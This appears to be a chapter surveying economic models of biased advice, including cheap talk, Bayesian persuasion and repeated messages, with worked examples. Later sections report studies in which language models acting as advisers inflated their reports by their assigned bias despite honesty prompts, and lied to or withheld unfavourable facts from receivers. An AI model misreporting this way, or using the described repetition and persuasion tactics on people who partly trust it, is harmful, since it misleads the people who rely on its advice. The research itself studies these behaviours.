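A decision maker who can check the outcome later can discourage misreporting by paying the adviser for accuracy. Forecasters' payments often follow a *scoring rule*, which calculates the payment from the forecast and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if an honest forecast earns the most on average. But its guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecaster cares only about the payment.

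In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the expert a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 50% or more, and the kickback is $100. She pays the forecaster $2,500 minus $2,500 times the squared error of the forecast, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who believes p and reports r then loses $2,500·(r − p)² on average, compared with reporting p. If he believes the chance of rain is 40%, reporting 50% costs him $25 and gains him $100, so he lies. If he believes it is 20%, the same report costs him $225, so he tells the truth. He lies whenever his belief is between 30% and 50%. Raising both $2,500 figures to $10,000 halves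 this range, to between 40% and 50%, but no finite payment eliminates it.

Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster for accuracy and also cancel his stake in the choice of venue. If the mayor pays him an extra $100 whenever she uses the park, he earns the same from either venue, and only the accuracy payment influences his forecast. He then expects to earn the most by reporting what he believes, whatever that is.

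This works only if the mayor knows the size of the kickback. If she thinks it is $80, he still has a stake of $20 and lies when his belief is between about 41% and 50%. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who knows the stake only roughly can still limit how far the expert misreports and how much she loses. The limits are tighter if the payment penalizes errors most steeply near the point where her decision changes. A lie that changes her decision when his belief is just below that point does her relatively little harm, because the park and the hall are then almost equally good.

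When a forecast determines how much to spend, any change in the forecast changes the amount, whereas in a yes-or-no decision a small change matters only near the threshold. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that asks experts about the risk of extreme weather before deciding how much to invest in flood barriers. Some of the experts may have ties to a construction company, and the city does not know their stakes. They prove that no finite budget for paying experts for accuracy can guarantee the decision the city would make if it knew their honest beliefs, unless the city ignores those beliefs altogether.

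Suppose a city bases its spending on an expert's forecast. Spending rises by ℓ for each unit of the forecast, so ℓ acts as the trust weight. The expert gains c for each unit of spending, but a misreport of size d loses the expert k·d² in accuracy payments. The gain, cℓd, grows in proportion to the lie, while the loss grows with its square, so a small enough lie always benefits the expert. The expert's best lie is cℓ/(2k), which raises spending by cℓ²/(2k). Halving ℓ therefore halves the lie and cuts its effect on spending to a quarter. Distrust protects the city in this case because the expert simply wants as much spending as possible.

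Wüthrich and colleagues find the same pattern in general. The least manipulation that any payment scheme can achieve grows as the experts' stakes rise relative to the payment budget, and as the decision responds more sharply to their beliefs. They also design a scheme that comes close to this limit for some kinds of decision by concentrating payments where the decision is most sensitive.

A large enough budget for accuracy payments can eliminate manipulation completely if the expert's stake comes from a bribe. A construction company that promises an expert a share of all flood spending has to pay that share even on money the city would have spent anyway, but it gains only from the extra spending the lie causes. Once accuracy payments make the lie small enough, the bribe costs the company more than it earns, so a rational company doesn't offer it.

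## What changes when the decision maker expects exaggeration

So far the manager has applied her weight to each report without asking why the forecast is so high. Suppose she learns that the adviser has a bias of 10, which adds 13.3 to each report when her weight is 0.75. She then subtracts 13.3 from every report before weighting it.

If the adviser can predict this, it adds another 13.3, and its reports now run 26.7 too high. If she then subtracts 26.7, it adds 13.3 more. The adviser always does best to add 13.3 more than she subtracts, so its exaggeration never settles at the amount she expects.

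A fixed trust weight, like any rule that turns a slightly higher report into a slightly higher decision, lets the adviser pick the decision it wants. A manager who understood this would see that her decisions were 10 too high and change the rule. A fixed weight can describe a manager who doesn't know about the bias or doesn't act on it, but it can't last once she and the adviser understand each other.

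### Categories that can be believed

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled what an adviser can convey through *cheap talk* when both sides know each other's interests. Cheap talk consists of messages that don't themselves affect either side's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In every *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own, a biased adviser can at most reveal which of several ranges contains the truth.

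A standard example shows why. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test language models. Suppose the manager must choose what share of a fund to reserve for late applications. The right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The adviser knows it exactly and wants her to reserve 0.12 more than that. Each side's loss is the squared distance between her decision and the one that side prefers.

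With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can credibly send two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The manager's best decision is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.13 for the first message and 0.63 for the second.

If the right share is 0.26, the adviser wants 0.38. That is 0.25 away from both possible decisions, 0.13 and 0.63, so the adviser is indifferent between the messages. If the right share is 0.20, the adviser wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so it truthfully sends the low message. It wants a share 0.12 above the right one, but the only lie available would raise her decision by 0.50.

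The same condition determines the length of each range. If the range below a boundary has length L and the range above it has length U, the two decisions lie L/2 below the boundary and U/2 above it. Their midpoint is (U − L)/4 above the boundary, and the adviser is indifferent only if this distance equals the bias b. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.12, the difference is 0.48, which gives lengths of 0.26 and 0.74. Three ranges would not fit, because the second and third would have to be longer than the first by 0.48 and 0.96, which add up to 1.44, more than the total length of 1.

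An adviser with a smaller bias can distinguish more ranges, up to four at b = 0.04 and seven at b = 0.01. When b is 0.25 or more, the adviser can convey nothing. The ranges are narrowest at the low end of the scale. At b = 0.04 the boundaries are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, so an adviser that favours high figures can be most precise when the truth is low.

With the two messages, the manager's expected squared error is 0.035, compared with 0.083 if she ignored the adviser. Her decisions are right on average, so the adviser gains nothing from its bias. The adviser's expected loss is 0.050, but it would be only 0.014 if the adviser always reported the exact share and she believed it. Both would prefer that, but she has no reason to expect exact honesty unless the adviser can commit to a reporting rule in advance.

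Cheap talk can also convey no information. If the manager ignores every message, the adviser has no reason to make its messages informative, so she is right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most ranges, and that the manager does better in that equilibrium as the two sides' preferences converge. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

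The laboratory measure of trust would be very misleading for this manager. If the adviser worded its two messages as "0.13" and "0.63", she would adopt each number outright. Her weight of advice would then be 1, the same as a completely gullible person's, even though she knows exactly how biased the adviser is.

### Inflated language and credulous listeners

Advisers with a conflict of interest often give exact figures that are too high, which the cheap-talk model does not explain. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) gives the example of financial analysts, whose overoptimistic recommendations deceive some investors. The paper shows that advisers can keep giving exact but inflated reports if some listeners are naive or if lying has a downside for the adviser.

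Suppose one forecasting system serves many city managers and knows the true number of applications. Its operator wants the managers to plan, on average, for 10 too many. A quarter of them are naive and adopt whatever figure they hear, while the rest are sophisticated and know how the system behaves. The system therefore adds 40 to the true number. The naive managers plan for 40 too many and the sophisticated ones subtract 40 and plan correctly, so the average is 10 too high.

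In general, the adviser adds b divided by the share of listeners who are naive. With a single naive manager, it added b divided by her trust weight, so the naive share now replaces the trust weight in the formula.

The escalation stops here because naive managers don't discount the report. If the adviser added 50, sophisticated managers, who expect 40, would plan for 10 too many, and naive managers would plan for 50 too many. The average would be 20 too high, which is more than the operator wants.

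Only the naive managers bear the loss, and it grows as they become rarer. If one manager in ten is naive, the adviser adds 100 to the forecast. The expected squared error across all managers is b² divided by the naive share. It rises from 400 to 1,000 when that share falls from a quarter to a tenth. Training some of the naive managers to discount the forecasts would therefore increase total harm, because it would hurt the remaining naive managers more than it helped the trained ones.

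The formula is the same for a single manager who may or may not be naive. If the adviser thinks there is a one in four chance that she is naive, it again adds 40. But it no longer gets the decision it wants, because a sophisticated manager ends up 10 below that decision and a naive one ends up 30 above it. Raising the report further would help if she is sophisticated and hurt if she is naive, and at 40 the two effects cancel. Kartik and colleagues point out that the listener need not be naive, as long as the adviser believes she might be.

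A penalty for lying leads the adviser to exaggerate even when every listener is sophisticated. Suppose the penalty is again 0.25 times the square of the distortion (κ = 0.25) and the bias is 10. The adviser exaggerated by 8 to a naive manager with full trust, but its exaggeration to a sophisticated manager approaches 40 once the true number is well above its lowest possible value. She subtracts the 40 and decides correctly, so the adviser incurs the penalty without changing her decision. But if it honestly reported 140, she would still expect exaggeration, subtract 40 and decide on 100, which is 40 too low.

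These results require a scale without an upper limit. If forecasts cannot exceed 200 and the usual inflation is 40, the adviser cannot add the full 40 when the true number is above about 160, and the decision maker cannot tell the highest numbers apart. Kartik and colleagues note that these numbers make up a smaller share of the range as the range widens. They also note that equilibria with coarse categories can survive when few listeners are naive, so inflated exact language is possible but not certain.

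Regulation is more useful when some listeners are naive. If all investors were sophisticated, a bank would choose to separate its analysts from its investment bankers, because the conflict of interest would only make its research less believable. When some investors are naive, the bank profits from misleading them, so it may keep the conflict. A rule that forces the separation then protects naive investors and makes no difference to sophisticated ones, who can already correct for the exaggeration.

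### More truth than theory predicts

Laboratory experiments have tested how closely people match these models. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that advisers' messages carried more information, and listeners relied on them more, than the most informative equilibrium allows. Average earnings on both sides were still very close to the prediction. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese participants in games with three and five possible states.

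One explanation is that people follow the escalation for only a step or two. An adviser who expects listeners to believe her adds her bias of 10. A listener who expects this subtracts 10, and an adviser who expects the subtraction adds 20. Because everyone stops early, the exaggeration stays modest and the messages remain informative. Economists call this *level-k* thinking, where k is the number of steps, and Hsieh and Wang sorted their participants by level.

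Advisers may also tell the truth because they dislike lying. In *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) designed an experiment to separate this motive from strategic reasoning. Most of the truth-telling in strategic situations was also what would have paid the adviser best, given her beliefs about the other side. This favours the strategic explanation, although someone who tells the truth for its own sake can also happen to choose the profitable message.

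The evidence on listeners is harder to interpret. Cai and Wang's listeners relied on messages more than the theory predicts, but the messages also revealed more than predicted, so some of the extra reliance was justified. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites Li, Özer and Subramanian (2022), among others, as evidence that listeners sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes discount them too much. In Cain and colleagues' coin-jar experiment, listeners who learned of the adviser's conflict of interest corrected for it too little.

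### Language models in the adviser's role

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models act as the adviser in the 0-to-1 example. They told each model the true state, its bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. Four were reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Others, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered without extended reasoning. The researchers logged 39,569 calls, with 200 states for nearly every combination of model, bias and prompt.

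Most of the models reported the true state plus their bias. For example, when the bias was 0.12 and the state was 0.40, the typical message was 0.52. With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. The next table shows how well the messages identified which of 20 equal intervals contained the state, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls.

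| Bias | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. They revealed almost the same amount whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

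At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the truth plus the bias, so these messages were not literally honest, despite the paper's title. The calls were split equally among three prompts, one of which told the model that accurate and honest communication was important. The models must therefore have shifted nearly all their reports even under that prompt.

The shift harms a naive reader, who hears 0.52 and chooses 0.52, as the adviser wants. A sophisticated reader who knows the bias subtracts 0.12 and chooses 0.40, so the exaggeration gains the adviser nothing. The receiver in the study could make this correction because it was a statistical program fitted to the models' messages and the true states. Few people who consult a chatbot have a record of both, and most would not know the size of its bias.

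Level-k thinking also predicts that an adviser that expects to be believed will add the bias once. If the receiver subtracted 0.12, the adviser would benefit from adding 0.24. But each call was a single exchange, and the prompt did not describe how the receiver would interpret the message, so nothing in the setup prompted the models to add the bias twice.

In a further test, the researchers told each model how many ranges the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 stated one in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never stated a correct range.

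The first analysis of these messages understated how much information the reasoning models conveyed. The program took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the states. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, which put labels and values on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated one of the seven correct ranges in 80% of its messages, but the program reported two ranges and an information score of 0.17. Analyzing each message format separately raised the score to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53.

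Another decoder used only a numerical summary of each message's wording, and it failed even on the plain numbers. It could not recover the value of a figure such as 0.0592, so messages that disclosed almost everything looked like noise. The researchers eventually checked the text of the messages directly against the correct ranges, without a fitted program.

A correct answer after a hint does not prove that a model worked out the equilibrium, because the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. When the researchers gave an impossible number of ranges as the hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%.

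The vaguer equilibrium messages would also have been a bad choice in this experiment. At a bias of 0.12, an adviser that reveals everything to the statistical receiver loses 0.014 on average, while one that uses the two ranges loses 0.050. The hint raised the adviser's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. So the results do not show whether these models would withhold information if doing so reduced their loss.

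The paper is a preprint. It varied the adviser's bias but not the reader's trust, so it does not show whether a language model adds more to its report for a sceptical reader, as the formula b/w implies.

### Claims that can be checked

In cheap talk models, the decision maker cannot check what the adviser says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with models of *verifiable disclosure*, in which an adviser can withhold facts but not lie. In those models, silence can reveal what an adviser is withholding. Suppose used-car sellers can prove their car's condition, on a scale of 0 to 10, at no cost. A seller with a 10 proves it. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has less than a 10, so a seller with a 9 gains by proving it too. The same reasoning applies at each step down the scale, until buyers assume that a silent seller has a 0.

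*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game between these extremes, which five language models played in a tournament. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Half of the facts could be checked, but the receiver had a limited number of checks and lost points for each one it used. The receiver then estimated all the facts. The sender's goal was for some estimates to be accurate and others too high. It lost points for each claim it made and was penalized if a check exposed a lie.

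To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers had Grok 4.1 Fast advise GPT-5-mini under three sets of rules. Under cheap talk, with no checks and no cost for making claims, the sender lied much more about facts of both kinds. Under disclosure, where the receiver automatically saw the truth of anything the sender mentioned, lying largely disappeared, but the sender left out more of the unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure, followed by the mixed game and then cheap talk. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and cheap talk removed both the checks and the cost of making claims, so the absence of checks may not account for all the extra lying.

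Leaving out a fact should not help a sender if the receiver treats silence as bad news. But in the mixed game with 24 facts, three of the receivers (Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini) filled the gaps with values that were, on average, almost exactly what they would have expected before hearing anything. This was somewhat reasonable, because every claim had a price, and a sender might leave out a good fact to save money.

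Receivers can also check too much. In the game with 12 facts, GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were about as accurate as those of the other receivers, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.83 to 0.86. But the deduction from its score for checking was 1.03, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for the others. This left it with an average payoff of −0.20, while the others earned between 0.36 and 0.56.

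## When distrust forces the adviser to give better evidence

An adviser that can say anything may respond to a lower trust weight by exaggerating more. It can't do this if it publishes a rule for its reports in advance and sticks to it. An online marketplace, for example, could announce which orders its fraud score flags and how often those warnings are right. A merchant can then use that record to decide how much to rely on a warning, and stronger wording gives the merchant no reason to rely on it more.

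Economists call it *commitment* when the adviser fixes a rule for turning evidence into messages before seeing the evidence, and the decision maker knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out the adviser's best rule in their 2011 paper *Bayesian Persuasion*, which gave this field its name.

Suppose that 25 of every 100 orders are fraudulent, and that the merchant checks an order only if she thinks the chance of fraud is at least 60% (illustrative numbers from Pan and colleagues). The marketplace knows which orders are fraudulent but wants her to check every order. If she couldn't verify its warnings and nothing bound it to tell the truth, it would flag every order and she would ignore the flags.

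A marketplace that commits to a published rule can do better. If the merchant fully trusts the rule, the marketplace can flag all 25 fraudulent orders in every 100, along with about 17 genuine ones. A flagged order is then fraudulent 60% of the time, which is just enough to make her check it, so she checks 42 orders when only 25 are fraudulent. The marketplace has chosen a rule with as many false alarms as she will tolerate, without telling any lies.

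### How strong a warning must be

The trust weight α here acts on probabilities, so the merchant checks an order if

(1 − α)·μ0 + α·ν ≥ q

where μ0 is her prior probability of fraud, ν is the posterior that a Bayesian would reach after the warning, and q is the belief at which she acts. Solving for ν gives the weakest warning that works:

ν = μ0 + (q − μ0)/α

With μ0 = 0.25 and q = 0.60, a merchant who fully trusts the adviser needs ν = 0.60. At a weight of 0.7, she needs ν = 0.25 + 0.35/0.7 = 0.75, so three in four warnings must be right.

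The best rule flags every fraudulent order, so the share of orders flagged times ν must equal μ0. The marketplace therefore persuades her with probability μ0/ν, which is 0.42 at full trust and one third at a weight of 0.7. A warning stronger than ν would mean flagging fewer orders with no change in how she treats them, and a weaker one would not persuade her.

The last column of the table assumes that checking a fraudulent order saves the merchant $4 and checking a genuine one costs her $6, so she is indifferent between checking and not checking when the probability of fraud is 60%.

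| Trust weight | Warnings that must be right | Orders she checks | Genuine orders flagged | Her gain per 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 42% | 22% | $0 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 33% | 11% | $50 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 26% | 2% | $92 |
| 0.467 | 100% | 25% | 0% | $100 |
| Below 0.467 | No single warning works | 0% | – | $0 |

A merchant who fully trusts the marketplace's warnings gains nothing from them, because the false alarms cost her as much as she saves by catching fraud. If she trusts the warnings less, the marketplace has to cut the false alarms, and she keeps the benefit. But if the weight she gives the warnings falls just below 0.467, even a warning that is never wrong can't persuade her, and she loses the entire gain.

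The forecasting adviser with a bias of 10 could offset a lower weight by raising its report, which left the city manager's decision unchanged. The marketplace can't offset distrust by exaggerating, because the meaning of a warning depends on how often warnings are right, so it can make its warnings more convincing only by making them more accurate.

Commitment also changes what a biased forecaster discloses. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2026) consider an adviser that always wants the estimate to exceed the truth by b and faces a decision maker who under-reacts. If the adviser can commit to only one message, its best rule is to reveal the full truth. Under any rule, the decision maker's estimates average to her prior mean, so the adviser can't raise them on average. It can only make them follow the truth more closely, which also reduces its own expected loss.

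If the merchant instead applies her weight to the log-odds, a single warning can still persuade her when that weight is below 0.467. At a weight of 0.4, a warning that is right about 93% of the time is enough.

### Repeating the message

An adviser that can send several messages may persuade even a merchant whose weight on probabilities is below 0.467. At a weight of 0.4, one conclusive warning raises the merchant's belief from 25% to 0.6·25% + 0.4·100% = 55%, short of the 60% she needs to check the order. If she then treats 55% as her new prior, a second conclusive warning raises her belief to 0.6·55% + 0.4·100% = 73%, and she checks the order. Each further warning closes 40% of the remaining distance to certainty. A Bayesian would be certain after the first warning, so repeating it would add nothing.

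Here repetition helps the merchant by getting her to act on true evidence she would otherwise ignore. But the adviser can also choose when to repeat itself. Suppose a city manager thinks a budget shortfall is 50% likely, and sets aside money in proportion to the probability she gives it. Her adviser wants that probability to be as high as possible. If she is Bayesian, no reporting rule can raise her average belief above 50%. If she has a weight of 0.5, no rule that sends only a single message can raise that average above 50% either.

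If the adviser can send several messages, it can start by revealing the truth. If no shortfall is coming, it then stops, and the manager's belief stays at 25%. If one is coming, it repeats the message until she is nearly certain. Across the two cases, her belief averages almost 62.5%, even though every message is true. Azrieli and Das give this example in abstract form and find a more complicated strategy that reaches 63.5%. So a manager who half trusts her adviser can be easier to exploit than one who trusts it fully.

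The adviser can even use the decision maker's doubts to make her believe something the adviser knows is false. In Azrieli and Das's version of a standard example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge starts at a 25% chance of guilt, convicts at 50% and gives evidence a weight of 0.5. With a single message, the prosecutor can win a conviction in at most a third of cases. In the other two thirds, the evidence shows that the defendant is innocent, but the judge still sees a 12.5% chance of guilt. The prosecutor can then order more tests, each with a small chance of wrongly indicating guilt, and the judge convicts if enough of them do.

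This strategy has a limit. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's belief in guilt after the tests averages at most 25%, so it can reach 50% in at most half of such cases. Even if every guilty defendant were convicted, the overall conviction rate could not exceed 0.25 + 0.75·0.5 = 62.5%.

Azrieli and Das study decisions with two options, where the adviser always prefers the same one. They assume that the listener never rules anything out completely, and that repeating the same evidence eventually brings her to the belief it supports. They prove that the adviser then gains from sending several messages in every such decision if and only if no message rule can push all the listener's possible beliefs to the same side of her prior. The partial updating described by α meets all three conditions.

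The result also depends on how the listener combines successive messages. If she waits until the end and discounts all the evidence once, repetition gains the adviser nothing. If she discounts each message towards her original prior of 25%, the merchant who gives the adviser a weight of 0.4 is at 55% after every conclusive warning and never checks the order. Azrieli and Das assume that each belief becomes the prior for the next message. This doesn't describe everyone, and they cite an experiment by Sarnoff (2025) in which many participants' latest belief did not fully determine how they responded to the next piece of evidence.

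In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) asks which updating rules leave the adviser nothing to gain from timing. In the model, the adviser sends up to two messages and the listener acts only at the end. A rule is *divisible* if she reaches the same belief whether she processes two messages together or one after the other. Under some technical conditions, divisible rules are exactly those for which two messages are never better or worse for the adviser than one.

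A constant weight on log-odds is divisible because the evidence from two messages adds up on that scale, so halving each part gives the same answer as halving the total. A constant weight on probabilities is not, and Kobayashi proves that the adviser then strictly gains from a second message in some decisions. A weight of 0.4 measured in the laboratory on a single message is therefore not enough to predict whether repetition will work.

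Messages with no content can also help the adviser if the listener neglects her own prior. Suppose she starts at 25% and halves her prior log-odds each time she updates. An empty message moves her to 37%, and a second moves her to 43%. In Kobayashi's version of the courtroom example, enough empty messages bring the judge so close to 50% that a final message almost always secures a conviction. Kobayashi considers such extreme results unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of messages or using a different updating rule.

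With a single message, it matters less if the listener neglects her prior. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) find that the general form of the best rule depends on how the listener distorts the signal, not on how she distorts her prior.

### Learning the weight from choices

The marketplace needs to know how much weight the merchant gives its reports to choose its rule, but it sees only whether she checks an order. Pan and colleagues show how it can learn the weight over many orders without losing much influence in the meantime.

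The marketplace tests a candidate weight by publishing the rule that would be best if the merchant had that weight. If she acts on a warning, her true weight is at least as high as the candidate. If she ignores it, her weight is lower. The marketplace learns nothing from an order without a warning, so it keeps the same rule until it issues one.

An adviser loses much more by overestimating the weight than by underestimating it. Suppose the true weight is 0.7. If the marketplace guesses 0.65, it makes its warnings slightly more accurate than they need to be. The merchant still acts on them, but they cover 31.7% of orders instead of 33.3%. If it guesses 0.75, she ignores every warning, and the share of orders on which it persuades her falls to zero. That loss is about 20 times as large, so an adviser that is unsure of the weight has good reason to give stronger evidence than it thinks necessary.

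Binary search, which always tests the middle of the remaining range, ignores this difference and can overshoot again and again. Pan and colleagues' *safe exploration* algorithm instead starts at the lowest weight that allows persuasion and works upwards in equal steps. When the merchant ignores a warning, it returns to the last weight that worked, squares the step size and starts climbing again. With a true weight of 0.7, it proceeds as follows:

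| Step size | Tests | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 fails | 0.47–0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 fails | 0.47–0.72 |
| 0.0625 | 0.53, 0.59 and 0.65 work, 0.72 fails | 0.65–0.72 |
| 0.0039 | 11 tests work, the 12th fails | 0.697–0.701 |

*Regret* is how many fewer successes the adviser expects in total than one that knew the weight from the start. By the paper's formulas, the marketplace's regret in the four stages in the table is about 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2 checked orders. A stage can include many tests that each add little regret, as the last one does, but never more than one failure that adds a lot.

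The algorithm stops searching once the remaining range is narrower than 1/T, where T is the total number of orders. Four stages are enough for 256 orders, five for about 65,000 and six for about 4 billion. Squaring the number of orders adds only one stage, which is why regret is of order log log T. Binary search guarantees regret of order log T, so squaring the number of orders roughly doubles the bound. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the log log T rate, and they extend the result to decisions with any finite number of options and possible states of the world. If the adviser must also learn the merchant's prior, regret in the general case grows at least as fast as log T.

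These guarantees assume that the merchant has a fixed weight and always acts on it. A merchant who occasionally ignores good advice would mislead the algorithm, because a single ignored warning rules out every weight above the one being tested. If a merchant with a weight of 0.7 happened to ignore the test at 0.53, the marketplace would never again try a weight above 0.53 and would keep sending warnings that were more accurate than necessary. Pan and colleagues leave noisy responses to future work.

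The merchant could also mislead the algorithm on purpose. If she fully trusts the marketplace, she does no better by following a warning that is right 60% of the time than by ignoring it. If she ignored it, the marketplace would treat her as more sceptical than she is and send her more accurate warnings. The model rules this out by assuming that she always takes the action that looks best for the current order.

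### When knowing the weight helps the decision maker

An adviser that learns the weight can aim its messages more precisely. But Pan and colleagues prove that, when the adviser commits to a single message in each round, a decision maker who under-reacts in this way is never worse off on average than she would be without any messages. If her discounted belief justifies changing her decision, the undiscounted evidence justifies it even more strongly. The proof doesn't cover repeated messages, which could let the prosecutor win convictions after the evidence had shown that the defendant was innocent.

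The merchant may or may not benefit when the adviser knows her weight, and Pan and colleagues give an example of each case. The payoffs here are theirs, and the marketplace setting is added as an illustration. Suppose one order in ten is fraudulent. The merchant ships an order if she thinks the chance of fraud is below 20%, checks it between 20% and 50%, and cancels it above 50%. She gains 4 points by checking a fraudulent order and loses 1 by checking a genuine one. The marketplace earns 2 points for each check and 10 for each cancellation.

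If the marketplace wrongly assumes full trust, it tries to get her to cancel by sending warnings that are right half the time. If it knows that her weight is 0.2 or one third, it tries to get her to check instead, because it can't get her to cancel.

| Merchant's weight | Marketplace assumes full trust | Marketplace knows her weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Warnings 50% right. She reaches 18%, ships everything and gains 0 | Warnings 60% right. She checks one order in six and gains 0.33 per order |
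| One third | Warnings 50% right. She reaches 23%, checks one order in five and gains 0.30 per order | Warnings 40% right. She checks one order in four and gains 0.25 per order |

At a weight of 0.2, the marketplace's mistake makes its warnings too weak to affect her decision, so she is better off when it knows how little she trusts it. At a weight of one third, the same mistake makes the warnings stronger than needed to make her check. If the marketplace knows her weight, it adds false alarms until a warning is only just convincing, and she pays for the extra checks.

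## How an adviser responds to a second source of advice

A city manager who receives a forecast from one system can put the same question to her own chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser that takes this possibility into account. The adviser can predict what the chatbot would answer, but it has to send its report before it knows whether she will ask.

### One report for two situations

The manager weights each source by its perceived precision (her prior variance over the source's noise variance), written r_A for the adviser and r_P for the personal AI. In her decision, the prior counts once, the adviser's report m counts r_A times, and the AI's answer a counts r_P times if she asks for it:

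without the AI: decision = (μ0 + r_A·m)/(1 + r_A)

with the AI: decision = (μ0 + r_A·m + r_P·a)/(1 + r_A + r_P)

The decision maker asks with probability p. The adviser tries to minimize its loss, which is the expected squared distance between her decision and a target.

In the grant example, her prior is 100 and the most accurate decision is 130, so an adviser aiming for accuracy targets 130. Suppose there is an even chance that she asks the AI, which would answer 110, and that she thinks each source is as precise as her prior, so both precisions are 1.

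If the adviser knew that she wouldn't ask the second source, it would report 160, because 100 and 160 average 130. If it knew that she would, it would report 180, because 100, 110 and 180 average 130. Since it must choose one number for both situations, its best report is about 166. This is closer to 160 than to 180 because the report makes up half of her decision when she doesn't ask and only a third when she does, so an error in the report moves her decision further when she doesn't ask. With this report, she decides on about 133 if she doesn't ask and 125 if she does, and the expected squared loss is about 15.

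The general formula has three parts:

m = target + (target − μ0)/r_A + Δ·(target − a)

In the example, the three parts are 130, 30 and about 6. The second part corrects for her prior, as the adviser would if it were her only source. The third is a counterweight, which raises the report when the AI's answer is below the target and lowers it when the answer is above. If the AI were going to answer 150 instead of 110, the counterweight would be −6 and the adviser would report 154.

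The size of the counterweight depends on p and on the *relative trust* t = r_P/(1 + r_A), which compares the influence of the AI with that of the prior and the adviser's report combined:

Δ = (1 + 1/r_A)·p·t / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

Here t is 0.5 and Δ is about 0.31, which the adviser multiplies by the 20 units between its target and the AI's answer.

The loss arises only because the adviser doesn't know whether she will ask. At p = 0 the adviser reports 160, at p = 1 it reports 180, and in both cases she decides on exactly 130. The loss is greatest at p = 1 − 1/(t + 2), which is 0.6 in this example. Her prior has no effect on the loss, because the adviser can fully correct for it whether or not she asks.

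A second opinion that the adviser can foresee is poor protection against bias. Suppose the operator wants the decision maker to plan for 140 applications when 130 would be best. If she always asks the AI, the adviser inflates its report to offset the AI's advice, and she still decides on 140. If she asks half the time, the formula gives a report of 189. This leads her to 133 when she asks and 145 when she doesn't, because the report is inflated even on the days when she skips the AI. Her average squared error is then 112, compared with 100 if she never asked.

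### More trust in the AI, less resistance

A manager who trusts her personal AI more is harder for the adviser to steer, but the adviser doesn't always respond by exaggerating more. The table varies how precise she thinks her AI is and keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Precision of the AI (r_P) | Relative trust (t) | Counterweight | Decision without the AI | Decision with the AI | Expected squared loss |
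|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 130.9 | 129.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 133.1 | 125.4 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8.0 | 134.0 | 118.0 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 131.6 | 112.0 | 163.9 |

The adviser has little to offset when the decision maker barely trusts the AI, but would have to exaggerate enormously to offset the AI's advice when she trusts it almost completely. At a precision of 20, the adviser would have to report 560 to bring her to 130 after she has heard the AI, and the same report would lead her to 330 if she hadn't asked the AI. So the adviser largely stops trying to offset the AI's advice and chooses its report for the case in which she doesn't ask the AI.

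The counterweight is largest at t = 1/√(1 − p), which is about 1.4 when she asks half the time and 3.2 when she asks 90% of the time. The more often she asks, the less the adviser risks by resisting even a highly trusted AI. With one source, a penalty for misreporting produces a similar rise and fall.

The loss, by contrast, always rises with relative trust. As t grows, the loss in this example approaches 200, which is half the squared distance between the AI's answer and the target.

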